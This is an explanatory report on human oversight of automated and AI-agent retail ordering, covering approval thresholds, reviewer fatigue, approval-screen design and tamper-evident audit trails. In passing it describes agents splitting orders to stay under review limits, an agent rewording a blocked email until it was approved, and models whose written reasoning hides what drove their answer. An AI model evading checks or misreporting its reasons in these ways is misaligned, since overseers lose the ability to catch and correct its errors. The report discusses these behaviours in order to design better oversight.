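The estimates were also a poor guide to which attempts had succeeded. Given one success and one failure, the models rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rescaling GPT's estimates to match actual results cut the average gap between estimates and results from 42 percentage points to one. But because the original estimates barely distinguished good work from bad, the rescaled ones would cluster around 35% and give a reviewer little help in choosing what to check.

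Telling the models to look for faults reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points. A second opinion from another model may add less than it appears to. When asked before the work began, all three models gave the same verdict on 87% of tasks, and that verdict was right only 13% of the time.

Other studies are somewhat more encouraging about ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) found that agents' scores were too high under all three methods it tested, but still useful for ordering cases by risk. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that calibration depended on the type of tool an agent used, so a firm should test an agent with its own ordering tools. Training may also help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), small models rewarded for confidence that matched their eventual results became better at recognising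 early which tasks they would fail. They did not reliably learn which attempts at the same task would fail. Results in a simulated online shop were inconclusive.

None of these studies tested stock orders, and newer models have since replaced the three that Kaddour and colleagues used. For now, a company can reasonably hold an order when the agent expresses doubt, but the agent's confidence is a weak reason to let an order through without a person's approval.

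### Orders that stay just under the threshold

People who dislike waiting for approval can divide a large purchase into several small ones. *Splitting Purchases* (2025), a guide from the Office of Inspector General in Palm Beach County, Florida, lists similar purchases from the same supplier just below a review limit as a warning sign. Carril (2022), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found an unusual number of US federal contracts clustered at the value above which stricter rules apply. The rules also discouraged some purchases altogether, and contracts under closer scrutiny performed worse. Those rules involve much more than a two-minute check, but the study shows that oversight can also do harm.

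Software can split orders without intending to deceive anyone. An agent instructed to avoid delays may do it, and a model that learns from results may start doing it because orders for 499 units arrive sooner than orders for 501. Even a simple formula does it if a cap spreads a large order over several days, as the 300-unit cap did after the promotion. A planner who reviews only orders above 500 units would not see these smaller orders.

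A firm can prevent this by applying the threshold to an item's total over a period as well as to each order. The item normally needs 900 units in nine days, with a standard deviation of 90, so a nine-day total above 1,200 would be unusual. When the capped system orders 300 units on the first morning, the total reaches 1,100 and the order passes. The second order would raise the total to 1,300, so it waits for a person, and the surplus stops at 200 units instead of growing to 900. Two small orders still pass if together they stay within the normal total. A firm also needs totals across items, because an error can be small on each item but large overall.

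### When the queue is too long

A planner with two hours a day for reviews, at two minutes each, can check 60 orders. If 90 cross the threshold, the firm should rank them by expected saving, p × d × L minus the costs, and review the top 60. The other 30 would also be worth reviewing at $4 each, but the planner has no time for them. In effect, each review now costs more than $4, because it includes the lost saving from another order the planner could have checked.

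In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) automated this kind of allocation for suspected fraud. Their system estimated which cases each analyst would probably get wrong, then assigned cases to minimise the total cost of errors within each analyst's capacity. It reduced that cost by an average of 8.4%. The nine analysts were simulated, so the result is better evidence for the method than for the exact size of the reduction.

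If requests arrive throughout the day, as they may from agents, approvals can become slow well before the planner reaches capacity. A planner who can review 30 requests an hour is busy half the time when 15 arrive each hour. With random arrivals and review times, the average request then takes four minutes, including the review. At 27 an hour it takes 20 minutes, and at 29 it takes an hour. A firm should leave some spare capacity, particularly before holidays, when forecasts change and planners are away.

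### If nobody answers in time

Every held order needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, suggests that systems refuse an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. This is sensible for a payment to an unknown supplier, but refusing a routine order can empty a shelf. The example item runs out after two missed days even with average demand.

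A better default depends on how much each mistake would cost. Suppose nobody has responded to the request to approve the order for 1,000 units. If demand has doubled, sending only the usual 100 and waiting a day loses about $300 in profit, assuming $3 a unit. If the forecast is wrong and the goods spoil, sending the full order loses $9,000. For goods that spoil, the system should send only 100 units whenever the chance of error exceeds 300 ÷ 9,300, or about 3%. If the goods keep and the surplus costs only $22, sending the full order is cheaper unless the
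 chance of error exceeds about 93%. The surplus costs more if nobody corrects the forecast, so the ceiling on the inventory position should still apply.

### Orders that are too small or missing

Unusually low orders need their own trigger for review. o9 Solutions' *Retail Replenishment New Features and Enhancements*, for example, describes both upper and lower limits for automatic approval. Other settings can remove an order before anyone sees it. According to Oracle's *Approve Replenishment Orders (rplapprv)*, an order that fails to meet a supplier's minimum is either deleted or set aside, depending on the setting for that supplier. A firm that chooses deletion should at least send the planner a daily list of the deleted orders.

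Oracle's planning product also has a "No Replenishment" alert for items that need stock but have no plan to receive any. But if the alert calculates need from the stock record, phantom inventory will also keep the alert from triggering. A sudden lack of sales is a sign that depends less on that record.

Holding a low order for approval would make a possible shortage worse. The system should send the order as proposed and ask someone to count the shelf. In the earlier phantom inventory example, the shop lost sales of about 80 units a day, or $1,680 a week at $3 profit per unit. If a count costs $4 and finds the error 90% of the time, it pays for itself whenever the chance of an error exceeds about 0.3%.

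### A sample set of thresholds

The table applies these calculations to four exception classes, which are groups of exceptions similar enough to share one rule. The numbers are illustrative and assume that each established item sells like the one in the example.

| Exception class | What triggers a check | Who checks | If nobody answers by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established item that keeps | Order above 190 units, or nine-day total above 1,200 | Planner | Send the order, up to the 1,500-unit ceiling |
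| Established item that spoils | Order above 150 units, or nine-day total above 1,200 | Planner | Send 100 units and hold the rest |
| New item or new supplier | Every order in the first eight weeks | Supply manager | Send nothing |
| Low or missing order | Order below 10 units, or a day without a sale | Shop or warehouse staff, by counting the shelf | Alert the supply manager and let the fallback policy order |

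A firm should estimate the workload before adopting such a table. Suppose it orders 2,000 items a day, of which 200 are perishable and 20 are new. If orders are normally distributed, the single-order limits would flag about ten perishable items and two or three of the others by chance, and all 20 new items would need approval. That makes about 32 reviews, or just over an hour's work, plus about three shelf counts. A promotion across a whole category could add a hundred more reviews in one morning.

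## Do human reviewers make the orders better?

The sample thresholds depend on a guess that the planner catches 60% of wrong orders and spoils 5% of good ones. Researchers have compared people's changes with the computer's original orders and forecasts in shops, offices and classrooms, and have found that the changes sometimes help and sometimes hurt. Much depends on whether the person has information that the software lacks.

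### Overriding conventional systems

Supermarket managers often know about things that the ordering system leaves out. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied orders, shipments and till data for 19,417 item-store combinations at five shops of one chain. The managers regularly ordered earlier than the system advised, moving orders from busy days to quiet ones. The system did not account for the work of handling goods in the shop, which the managers had to find staff to do. They were partly making their own week easier, but handling also costs the chain money. The researchers concluded that the managers improved on the system by taking account of this cost and of the sales to be gained from fuller shelves.

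The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and made similar ones automatically. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. If planners make the same correction every week, the software probably lacks an input, and adding it is better than paying people to keep correcting the orders. The data come from only five shops, and the managers chose which orders to change, so the study can't show exactly what their changes were worth.

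In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool has little sales history for a new part, so a merchant's knowledge of the market counts for more. The merchants were deciding which parts to remove from the range rather than how many to order, so the percentage may not apply to replenishment.

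If the pattern does apply, a firm could let merchants overrule the software on growing products and restrict them elsewhere. Growing products would be a small part of the range. The web appendix to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a later experiment at a spare parts chain, where 521 of the 17,476 items listed (3%) were growing.

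### Small changes and hopeful ones

Planners more often change the forecast than the order. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual outcomes. In three of the companies, people's adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

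Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, interviewed companies' forecasters and watched their review meetings. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. At the three companies where this helped, it cut the average error by only 3.6 percentage points. If the forecasters had made only their downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. More than a third of the upward adjustments raised a forecast that should have been lowered.

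The explanation offered for the large adjustments is that a forecaster who doubles a forecast has to defend it if it proves wrong, and so usually has a good reason, such as a promotion that the software doesn't account for. Many small adjustments looked more like a way for forecasters to show they were doing their job. Enthusiasm in the sales department may explain the excess of upward adjustments.

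Fildes and Goodwin regard small forecast adjustments mainly as a waste of time. In the running example they are also expensive, because raising the forecast by 10 units a day adds 90 units to the order.

At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The forecasters were often trying to estimate a level that demand would rarely exceed, to keep the shelves from running empty, but they still called it a forecast. Avoiding empty shelves is a reasonable aim, but the base-stock formula already serves it by adding 180 units of safety stock. If the planner also raises the forecast to 110 for this purpose, the extra 90 units increase that protection by half without anyone deciding to pay for it.

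*Forecast value added in demand planning* found the same general pattern in a larger set of about 147,000 forecasts pooled from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the items. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, and large downward ones usually improved it.

### A formula, a language model and a person

A language model can also use some of the information that people bring to these decisions, such as the season or a late delivery. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek and colleagues) introduces InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems. In 720 of them, demand is artificial and follows patterns such as sudden jumps, gradual trends and seasons. The other 600 use a year of weekly sales for 200 H&M garments. Orders arrive immediately, after four periods, or unpredictably, and in the unpredictable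 case a quarter never arrive.

The researchers compared four ways of ordering: a base-stock formula with a cap alone, a language model alone, a model that could change the formula's order, and a model that estimated demand and delivery times for the formula to use. The score is total profit as a share of what a firm would earn if it served every customer and never held leftover stock. A perfect score is 1, and a loss counts as 0. These are the results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

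| Who sets the order | All problems | Artificial demand, reliable deliveries | H&M sales, reliable deliveries | Some orders lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's order | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Formula, using the model's estimates | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

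Letting the model make the final decision gave the best overall score, but only because of the lost orders. The formula kept counting them as stock on the way, while the model often detected that they were overdue. When deliveries were reliable, it worked best for the model to estimate demand and the formula to calculate the order. Few firms lose a quarter of their orders, and a simple rule for querying overdue deliveries would deal with much of the problem.

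The formula was also a fairly weak baseline. Much commercial forecasting software can follow a trend, but the formula was slow to do so because it gave all past demand equal weight. The scores also depended on which language model was used. With GPT-5 Mini, all three arrangements that used a language model scored about 0.46, barely more than the formula alone.

In one problem, the language model, Gemini, treated random variation as a shift in demand. Demand varied randomly around 100 units, but after a period with demand of 145, Gemini forecast 145 to 150. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. In the running example, a forecast of 145 would add 405 units to the target. Fildes and Goodwin saw human forecasters make the same mistake, finding an explanation for every random movement in a sales graph. A planner prone to this mistake may therefore find the model's explanation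 convincing even when it is wrong.

Gemini also barely adjusted its orders to the cost of running out. As shortages became more expensive relative to leftover stock, the ideal share of periods ending with stock on the shelf rose from 50% to 95%. Delivery delays prevent any method from matching those figures exactly, but the formula's share rose from 47% to 60%, while Gemini's rose only from 74% to 76%.

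### The classroom experiment

Baek and colleagues then added people in a classroom experiment, in which 69 participants played an online ordering game with real sales of three garments: swimwear, a blazer and a pair of trousers. Each person was to manage all three, one at a time, with a different, randomly assigned division of work for each. Some did not finish, which left 187 games. The researchers also ran the formula, and the model with the formula's advice, on the same garments without a person.

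| Who sets the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's order | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing both orders and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People who saw the model's advice and made the final decision did best. They outperformed the model alone, people with only the formula, and the model with occasional human guidance, and each difference was statistically significant. The model scored slightly lower with occasional guidance than alone, although the researchers reported no test of that difference. An instruction such as "be conservative", given once every four periods, may be a poor substitute for changing a particular order.

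The average could be misleading. If weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, the group would do better than either the model or people alone, even though no player had beaten both the model and their own unaided score. Nobody played the same game both with and without the model's advice, so the researchers compared the spread of scores in different groups. Suppose 80% of people would score 0.5 or less even if each were credited with the better of their own unaided score and the model's. If only 30% of people with advice score 0.5 or less, then at least 50% must have done better with advice than both the model and they themselves would have done alone.

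By this method, at least 60% of people gained on the swimwear, at least 30% on the blazer and at least 36% on the trousers. The samples were small, and the figure for the blazer could plausibly be from 12% to 58%. The average gain over the better of person and model was clearly positive only for the swimwear, and it was close to zero for the blazer, where the model already did well.

The participants had almost no information that the model lacked, but they helped by noticing things it sometimes missed. A quarter of the trouser orders never arrived, and people ordered more when the model's orders still assumed that the missing trousers would come. They also ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. The model was capable of the same reasoning, but it and the participants didn't make the same mistakes at the same time.

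### From one item to thousands

Each participant in this game managed one garment, made every ordering decision and saw the result in the next period. The game also showed customer demand even when the garment was out of stock, which a shop's till doesn't record. The game didn't affect anyone's grade, and the players didn't have to stack shelves or satisfy a sales department.

The four forecasters at the retailer Fildes and Goodwin studied had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves each forecaster about 22 seconds per forecast. They adjusted about 8% of the forecasts, or about 520 each, which allows under five minutes per adjustment if they did nothing else. A firm can't give every order the attention that the experiment's participants gave theirs. It can come closer for the few dozen orders that cross an approval threshold, but the threshold is designed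 to select unusual orders, and the experiment didn't test people who see only those.

Feedback is also slower in a real business. If a planner approves the order for 1,000 units after the promotion, the goods arrive eight days later and the surplus takes another nine days to sell. By then the planner has reviewed hundreds of other orders and may never connect the full storeroom with that decision.

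A planner, however, can phone a supplier, ask marketing about next week's promotion or send someone to count a shelf, which the experiment's participants could not do. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much a planner can improve a few carefully checked orders, though it may still overestimate the improvement when the planner has a long queue to review.

### Why combinations often disappoint

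The classroom result is unusual. The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The estimated shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small but statistically significant.

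This comparison sets a high bar, because a team that does better than people alone still falls short if the AI alone would have done better. It is the right comparison for a firm deciding whether to add a reviewer to a system that already works. Combinations tended to fall short on decision-making tasks and showed more promise on creative ones, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' own business school. They also did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time and giving people the final decision made the results worse.

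The override studies fit this pattern. Merchants' overrides lost money on mature products, for which the tool had plenty of data, and made money on growing products, for which it had little. In the classroom, people with only the formula scored 0.466 and the model scored 0.482, so they were about equally accurate and each could correct some of the other's mistakes. A reviewer who is much less accurate than the system needs a way to know when not to override it. One way is to approve orders by default and intervene only on specific evidence, such as a lost delivery.

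Another part of the conflict comes from what the studies measure. Review can make orders less accurate and still save money, as long as the planner's own mistakes are small. Suppose a planner reviews 1,000 orders, of which 50 are wrong, and performs at the rates assumed for the illustrative thresholds. The planner corrects 30 of the wrong orders but spoils about 48 of the 950 good ones. Wrong orders rise from 50 to about 68, so review would look harmful in an experiment that counted correct answers. But each corrected order saves $500 and each spoiled one costs $30, so the firm gains about $15,000 and loses about $1,400.

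Review is therefore most likely to improve orders when the planner knows something the system doesn't, has enough time to use it and can find out later whether the change was right. Of these, the extra information matters most. The classroom result suggests that a fresh look can help even without it, but probably less when the reviewer is tired or the system is already very accurate.

### Tired reviewers and trusted machines

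Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as requests accumulate. Both lead reviewers to approve orders without checking them properly, but they need different remedies. A tired planner may check the first twenty orders well and the next fifty badly, so a shorter queue could help. It won't help a planner who trusts the system too much, who may approve even the first order of the day without looking at it.

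The clearest measurement of fatigue is still Anthropic's coding experiment, in which testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin of a similar pattern in forecast review meetings, where people changed fewer forecasts as they tired and felt they had done enough to justify the meeting. This is only an anecdote, but such meetings take a lot of time. The pharmaceutical company in their study held 17 a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

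The anecdote also describes people making two opposite mistakes in one meeting. They adjusted forecasts that needed no change, then approved others that might have needed one. Urging them to be more critical could lead to more needless adjustments. It would be better to focus their attention where it matters most, which is why Fildes and Goodwin advise reviewing the most important products first. If planners start with the orders where a mistake would cost most, the orders they approve when tired will be those where a mistake would cost least.

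A firm can test whether its planners become less likely to change orders as a review session goes on by shuffling a sample of the orders they review. Suppose they change 20% of the orders they see in the first half-hour and 5% of those they see after two hours. Because the sequence was random, with a large enough sample the difference must come from the planners rather than the orders.

### What the review screen should show

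A good approval screen can give the reviewer some of the missing information, but too much information can also distract. In two experiments described in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, forecasters received a baseline forecast, the average increase in sales from past promotions, and further facts and comments about the current promotion. The extra material distracted them from the average, and they misinterpreted some of it. The screen should therefore show a few figures first and put the rest behind a link. For the mistaken order after the promotion, it might look like this.

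| Part of the screen | What the planner sees |
|---|---|
| Proposed order | 1,000 units, $10,000 |
| Baseline order | 100 units, from the formula with last year's average demand |
| Reason for escalation | Order above 190 units; forecast has risen from 100 to 200 units a day |
| Recent sales | 200 units a day last week, 100 yesterday |
| Missing data | No promotion calendar for this item; last shelf count 40 days ago |
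| Cost of a mistake | $9,000 if the forecast is wrong and the goods spoil; about $300 a day if demand has doubled |
| Choices | Send 1,000, send 100 or enter another quantity, with a reason |

The baseline gives the planner an independent number to compare with the proposal. The reason for escalation directs the planner to the forecast, because any problem with the order's size starts there. The line on missing data is useful because software rarely reports what data it lacks. In this case, the planner can see from it that a call to marketing would settle the matter. If an agent proposed the order, its written explanation should come below these figures, because a fluent account of a nonexistent trend can be persuasive.

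Planners also need to be able to correct whichever number is wrong. If the screen lets them change only the order, the forecast stays at 200 and the software proposes another large order the next morning. If it lets them change only the forecast, they may raise it to get more safety stock, as the retailer's forecasters did. Separate fields for expected demand and safety stock would make the purpose of each change clear.

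Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording a reason for every adjustment. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. Having to write a sentence would discourage planners from making changes just to show that they are working. But if they can approve an order with one click and only have to write a sentence when they change it, tired planners have one more incentive to approve. The screen should ask for a short reason for both approvals and changes, such as "promotion confirmed with marketing" or "forecast wrong, promotion over". A drop-down list is quicker, though people in a hurry may always pick the first item.

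The reasons become more useful when the planner later sees the results. A few weeks after each change, the software can compare actual stock and sales with an estimate of what the original order would have produced. If a planner cut the order from 1,000 units to 100 and customers kept buying 100 a day, the screen would show that the change avoided 900 surplus units. The estimate is less reliable after a stockout, when sales understate demand. Even so, planners who learn that most of their increases left surplus stock have a reason to make fewer of them.

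None of this shows whether planners are paying attention today. To test that, the firm can mix deliberately wrong orders into the queue. The ordering system must mark every test order, hide the mark from the planner and never send the order, whatever the planner decides. The errors should resemble those that actually occur, such as a forecast left high after a promotion, a delivery counted twice or a price that doesn't match the contract. Catching an obvious error, such as an order for a million units, doesn't show that a planner would catch a realistic one. The firm can also include copies of past orders that turned out to be right, to measure how often planners spoil good orders.

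Estimating how often a planner catches errors takes a fair number of tests. If a planner catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the observed catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If the planner catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. At one two-minute test each working day, 100 tests take about five months. A firm with several planners can pool their results to get an answer sooner.

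Planners should know that the tests exist, and the firm should first use the results to fix the queue. If the catch rate is low, the firm should hold fewer orders or hire another reviewer. Punishing individuals for missed tests would teach them to reject anything that looks unusual, including the large order that a shop needs when demand really has doubled.

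## What must the audit trail record?

A planner who approved the order for 1,000 units can learn from the mistake only if the firm still has the numbers behind it. The stock database overwrites its figures with every sale and delivery, so by the time the surplus arrives, nobody can look up the figures the software used eight days earlier. The firm needs an audit trail, a separate record that lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct who or what decided on an order, on what data, with which version of the software and under whose authority.

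Anyone investigating a bad order will want to know why the system chose that quantity, which data, versions and limits it used, who approved it, what happened next, and which other orders share the fault. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for AI agents in general and adds the question of whether the evidence can be trusted. It also proves that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many other events the log contains. For example, a log that records who approved an order but not when can't show that the approval came before the order went out.

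### A record of the 1,000-unit order

The table lists the fields and fills them in for the order that followed the forgotten promotion. The details are illustrative. An agent runs the forecast and the ordering formula. The firm holds orders above 190 units for a planner to review but has not yet set a ceiling on the inventory position.

| Field | What to record | The order for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
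| Decision | Unique number, item, site and time | No. 48213, 12 May, 06:00 |
| Stock data | Values as they stood at that time | 280 on hand, 700 on order, none owed; last shelf count 40 days ago |
| Sales data | Sales and prices that the forecast used | 200 a day at $11 from 4 to 10 May; 100 at $13 on 11 May |
| Forecast | New and previous values | 200 units a day, previously 100 |
| Target | Value and settings | 1,980 units; lead time 8 days, review period 1 day, z = 2, σ = 30 |
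| Baseline order | Order from the simple formula | 100 units |
| Quantity | Proposed and final | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Versions | Forecasting model, language model, prompt and settings | Forecast 14, agent model 3, prompt 6, settings 31 |
| Tool calls | Each request and its full response | Promotion calendar searched from 4 May: no entries; formula run with a forecast of 200 |
| Agent's text | Written reasoning, labelled as the model's own account | "Sales have doubled, so the shop needs more stock" |
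| Limits | Each limit, its value and the result | Approval above 190: triggered; position ceiling: none set |
| Approval | Person, time, reason and what the screen showed | Duty planner, 09:14, "higher demand"; copy of screen attached |
| Supplier messages | Everything sent and received | Order sent 09:15; 1,000 units confirmed at $10 for 20 May |
| Outcome | Deliveries, sales and surplus, added later | 1,000 delivered; sales stayed near 100 a day; 900 surplus |

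An investigator can work backwards from the quantity. The target of 1,980 minus the position of 980 gives 1,000, so the subtraction is right. Nine days at 200 units plus 180 gives 1,980, so the formula is right too, which leaves the forecast as the source of the error. The sales data show that the shop sold 200 units a day for a week at a lower price, then 100 a day again when the price went back up. The agent searched the promotion calendar and found nothing, so the shop must have run a promotion that nobody had entered. The planner's reason shows that the planner also mistook the extra sales for growth.

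The calendar entry is useful because it shows that the agent searched and found nothing. The firm therefore needs to change how marketing reports promotions. If the agent hadn't searched, the firm would need to change the agent instead.

### Finding the other orders

The same fields can show which other orders went wrong. The investigator searches for every item that sold at a reduced price between 4 and 10 May, had no entry in the calendar and had a forecast based on those days. If someone runs this search on 13 May, a week before the deliveries are due, the firm learns about these orders while the goods are still with the suppliers.

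A promotion can also draw customers away from similar products. Suppose sales of a rival brand fell from 100 to 60 units a day that week, and the model lowered its forecast to match. With the same safety stock, the rival's target falls to 9 × 60 + 180 = 720 units. If its inventory position is 980, the software orders nothing for three days, although customers have gone back to buying 100 a day. The price search won't find this item, because its price never changed, but a search for forecasts that moved by more than 30% would find it if the firm also recorded decisions not to order.

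The trail therefore needs an entry for every item on every ordering day, even when the system orders nothing, because the reason could be "position above target", "blocked by budget" or "replenishment switched off". *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design in which a controlling agent writes exactly one log entry for each decision about a proposal, and names the rule that a refused proposal would have broken. Requiring one entry per decision also makes gaps visible. If a firm reviews 2,000 items a day and the log has only 1,994 entries, the software never considered six items.

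The audit trail should also record refused attempts. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that rewrote an email after a policy check blocked it, and then obtained approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or an attempt to get around the rule. The same applies to an agent that is refused an order for 1,000 units and then proposes two orders of 500.

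After a bad software update, the firm would search for orders made with the same model version, so an entry such as "latest version" is useless. Vendors may change a hosted language model without changing its everyday name, so the record should hold the most exact identifier the vendor provides.

### Replaying a decision

An auditor may want to read a record to see what the system did, replay a decision by running it again, or explain it by finding which inputs made the difference. With a base-stock formula, anyone with a calculator can replay and explain an order. A forecast of 200 gives an order for 1,000 units and a forecast of 100 gives an order for 100, so the forecast explains the surplus. A firm can also rerun a learned forecast if it kept the trained model and that morning's data. An agent is harder to rerun because its language model may give a different answer to the same input.

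Language models usually choose words partly at random. A firm can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the likeliest next word, but the output may still vary. The main cause, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, is that the server's load varies. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition. A server processes several customers' requests as a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. A tiny difference in the total may change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that changes the text that follows.

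Engineers can keep the order of addition constant, but this slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for the earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually can't make this change itself. The change wouldn't be enough to guarantee the same output anyway, because live databases, retries and retrieved documents also vary, as *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out. For example, an agent rerun on 13 May would read a different stock record.

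Agents can also make the same decision but take different actions to reach it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs on made-up financial tasks. In one task, agents had to choose whether to repair, escalate or quarantine faulty data. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three attempts on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, it chose quarantine every time but called the tool for alerting a person only once. An ordering agent could similarly propose 100 units twice but email the supplier only one of those times.

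The small open model Qwen 2.5 7B was more consistent, repeating both its decision and its sequence of tools on all 50 cases of another task, over eight attempts each. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and none of the tasks involved stock. When the study's software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default label, and the logs don't show where. Some of the repeated decisions may therefore be repeated failures to read the answer. An audit trail should record each time a default is used in this way.

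The practical remedy is to store every response from the model and the tools, and to supply those responses during replay. *Chronicle* (2026) reports that full replay reproduced each of six recorded agent failures identically 20 times without calling the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict mode that compares the replay with the record event by event and stops at the first difference. This lets engineers find where a change in the surrounding code alters a past decision, but it doesn't show what the model would do if asked again.

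To learn that, the firm has to change an input and run the model again. In the example, it would replace the calendar's empty response with "promotion, 4 to 10 May" and check whether the agent still ordered 1,000 units. Existing tools only partly support this. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, lists this kind of rerun as experimental. The rerun agent receives a substituted model response, but a substituted tool response, such as the calendar's, changes only the output record. Because the model's answers vary, the firm should also run each version many times. If the agent orders 1,000 units in 18 of 20 runs without the calendar entry and in two of 20 with it, the missing entry probably caused the order.

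### Can the agent's own reasons explain the order?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the evidence is against relying on this text as an explanation of the answer. In a common test, researchers put a hint to the answer in the prompt, find questions on which the hint changes the model's answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, models trained to reason mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time.

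*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models built to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, though still not entirely. According to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, and models can keep writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer. An agent deciding whether to reorder a familiar item may do this, because the decision is easy.

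These experiments used test questions rather than stock orders, so they can't show how often an ordering agent's reasons would mislead. But in replenishment, a supplier's email could play the same role as the planted hint. Suppose the email warned of a coming shortage and the agent raised its order because of it, but wrote only that sales had doubled. A planner who read that reason would check the sales figures, find them correct and never look at the email. The stored inputs would show that the agent had read the email.

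The agent's explanation is still worth keeping as a lead. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a way to test such explanations by changing the factor the model called decisive. If the agent wrote that doubled sales justified the order, the firm can rerun the decision with sales at the original 100 units a day. If the agent still orders 1,000, something other than the doubled sales led to the order. Until the firm has run this test, the record should label the explanation as the model's account, and a manager should not accept it as the reason for a loss.

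### Protecting the record

People who have made a costly mistake may be tempted to edit the log, and an agent with excessive permissions could damage it by accident. Append-only storage lets software add entries but not change or delete them. If the duty planner discovers on 13 May that the recorded reason was wrong, the planner adds a new entry to correct it and the old one stays.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash is a short code that software calculates from data, and changing even one digit of the data produces a different code. The software calculates each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes the final quantity in entry 48213 from 1,000 to 100, its hash no longer matches, and neither does the link to entry 48214. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built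 a small open-source version that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every hash after it, or delete the most recent entries. A firm can guard against this by sending the latest hash to its outside auditor every evening. A rewritten log would no longer match the auditor's hash, and the auditor doesn't need to see any orders. Digital signatures add evidence of which system wrote each entry. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed provided any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

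An intact chain does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log is complete. If a worker types 1,000 for a delivery of 100, the chain will preserve the false number. If an agent sends an order by email, outside the ordering system, the order never enters the log and the chain stays intact. To find such orders, the firm has to compare the trail with suppliers' invoices and delivery notes. To prevent gaps in its own records, the ordering system should write each entry before it sends the order, and hold the order if the write fails.

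### Access, retention and cost

The trail contains contract prices, suppliers' emails and planners' names, so few people should be able to read all of it. A planner needs the records for certain items, and an auditor needs a sample of complete records. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content to a minimum, logging who inspects the records, and not using the logs as an excuse for surveillance of workers. For instance, a record of how long each planner looked at each screen could help a firm detect rushed approvals, but the firm could also use it to score planners' productivity.

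How long to keep records depends on what they are for. The outcome of the example order is clear within a month, but disputes can take longer, since buyers and sellers in most American states have four years to sue over a sale of goods. A firm could keep the table's fields for that long and delete bulky prompts and documents sooner, except for orders in dispute. Once it deletes the prompts and documents, it can no longer replay the decisions that relied on them. If it keeps a hash of a deleted email, it can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't recover the text from the hash.

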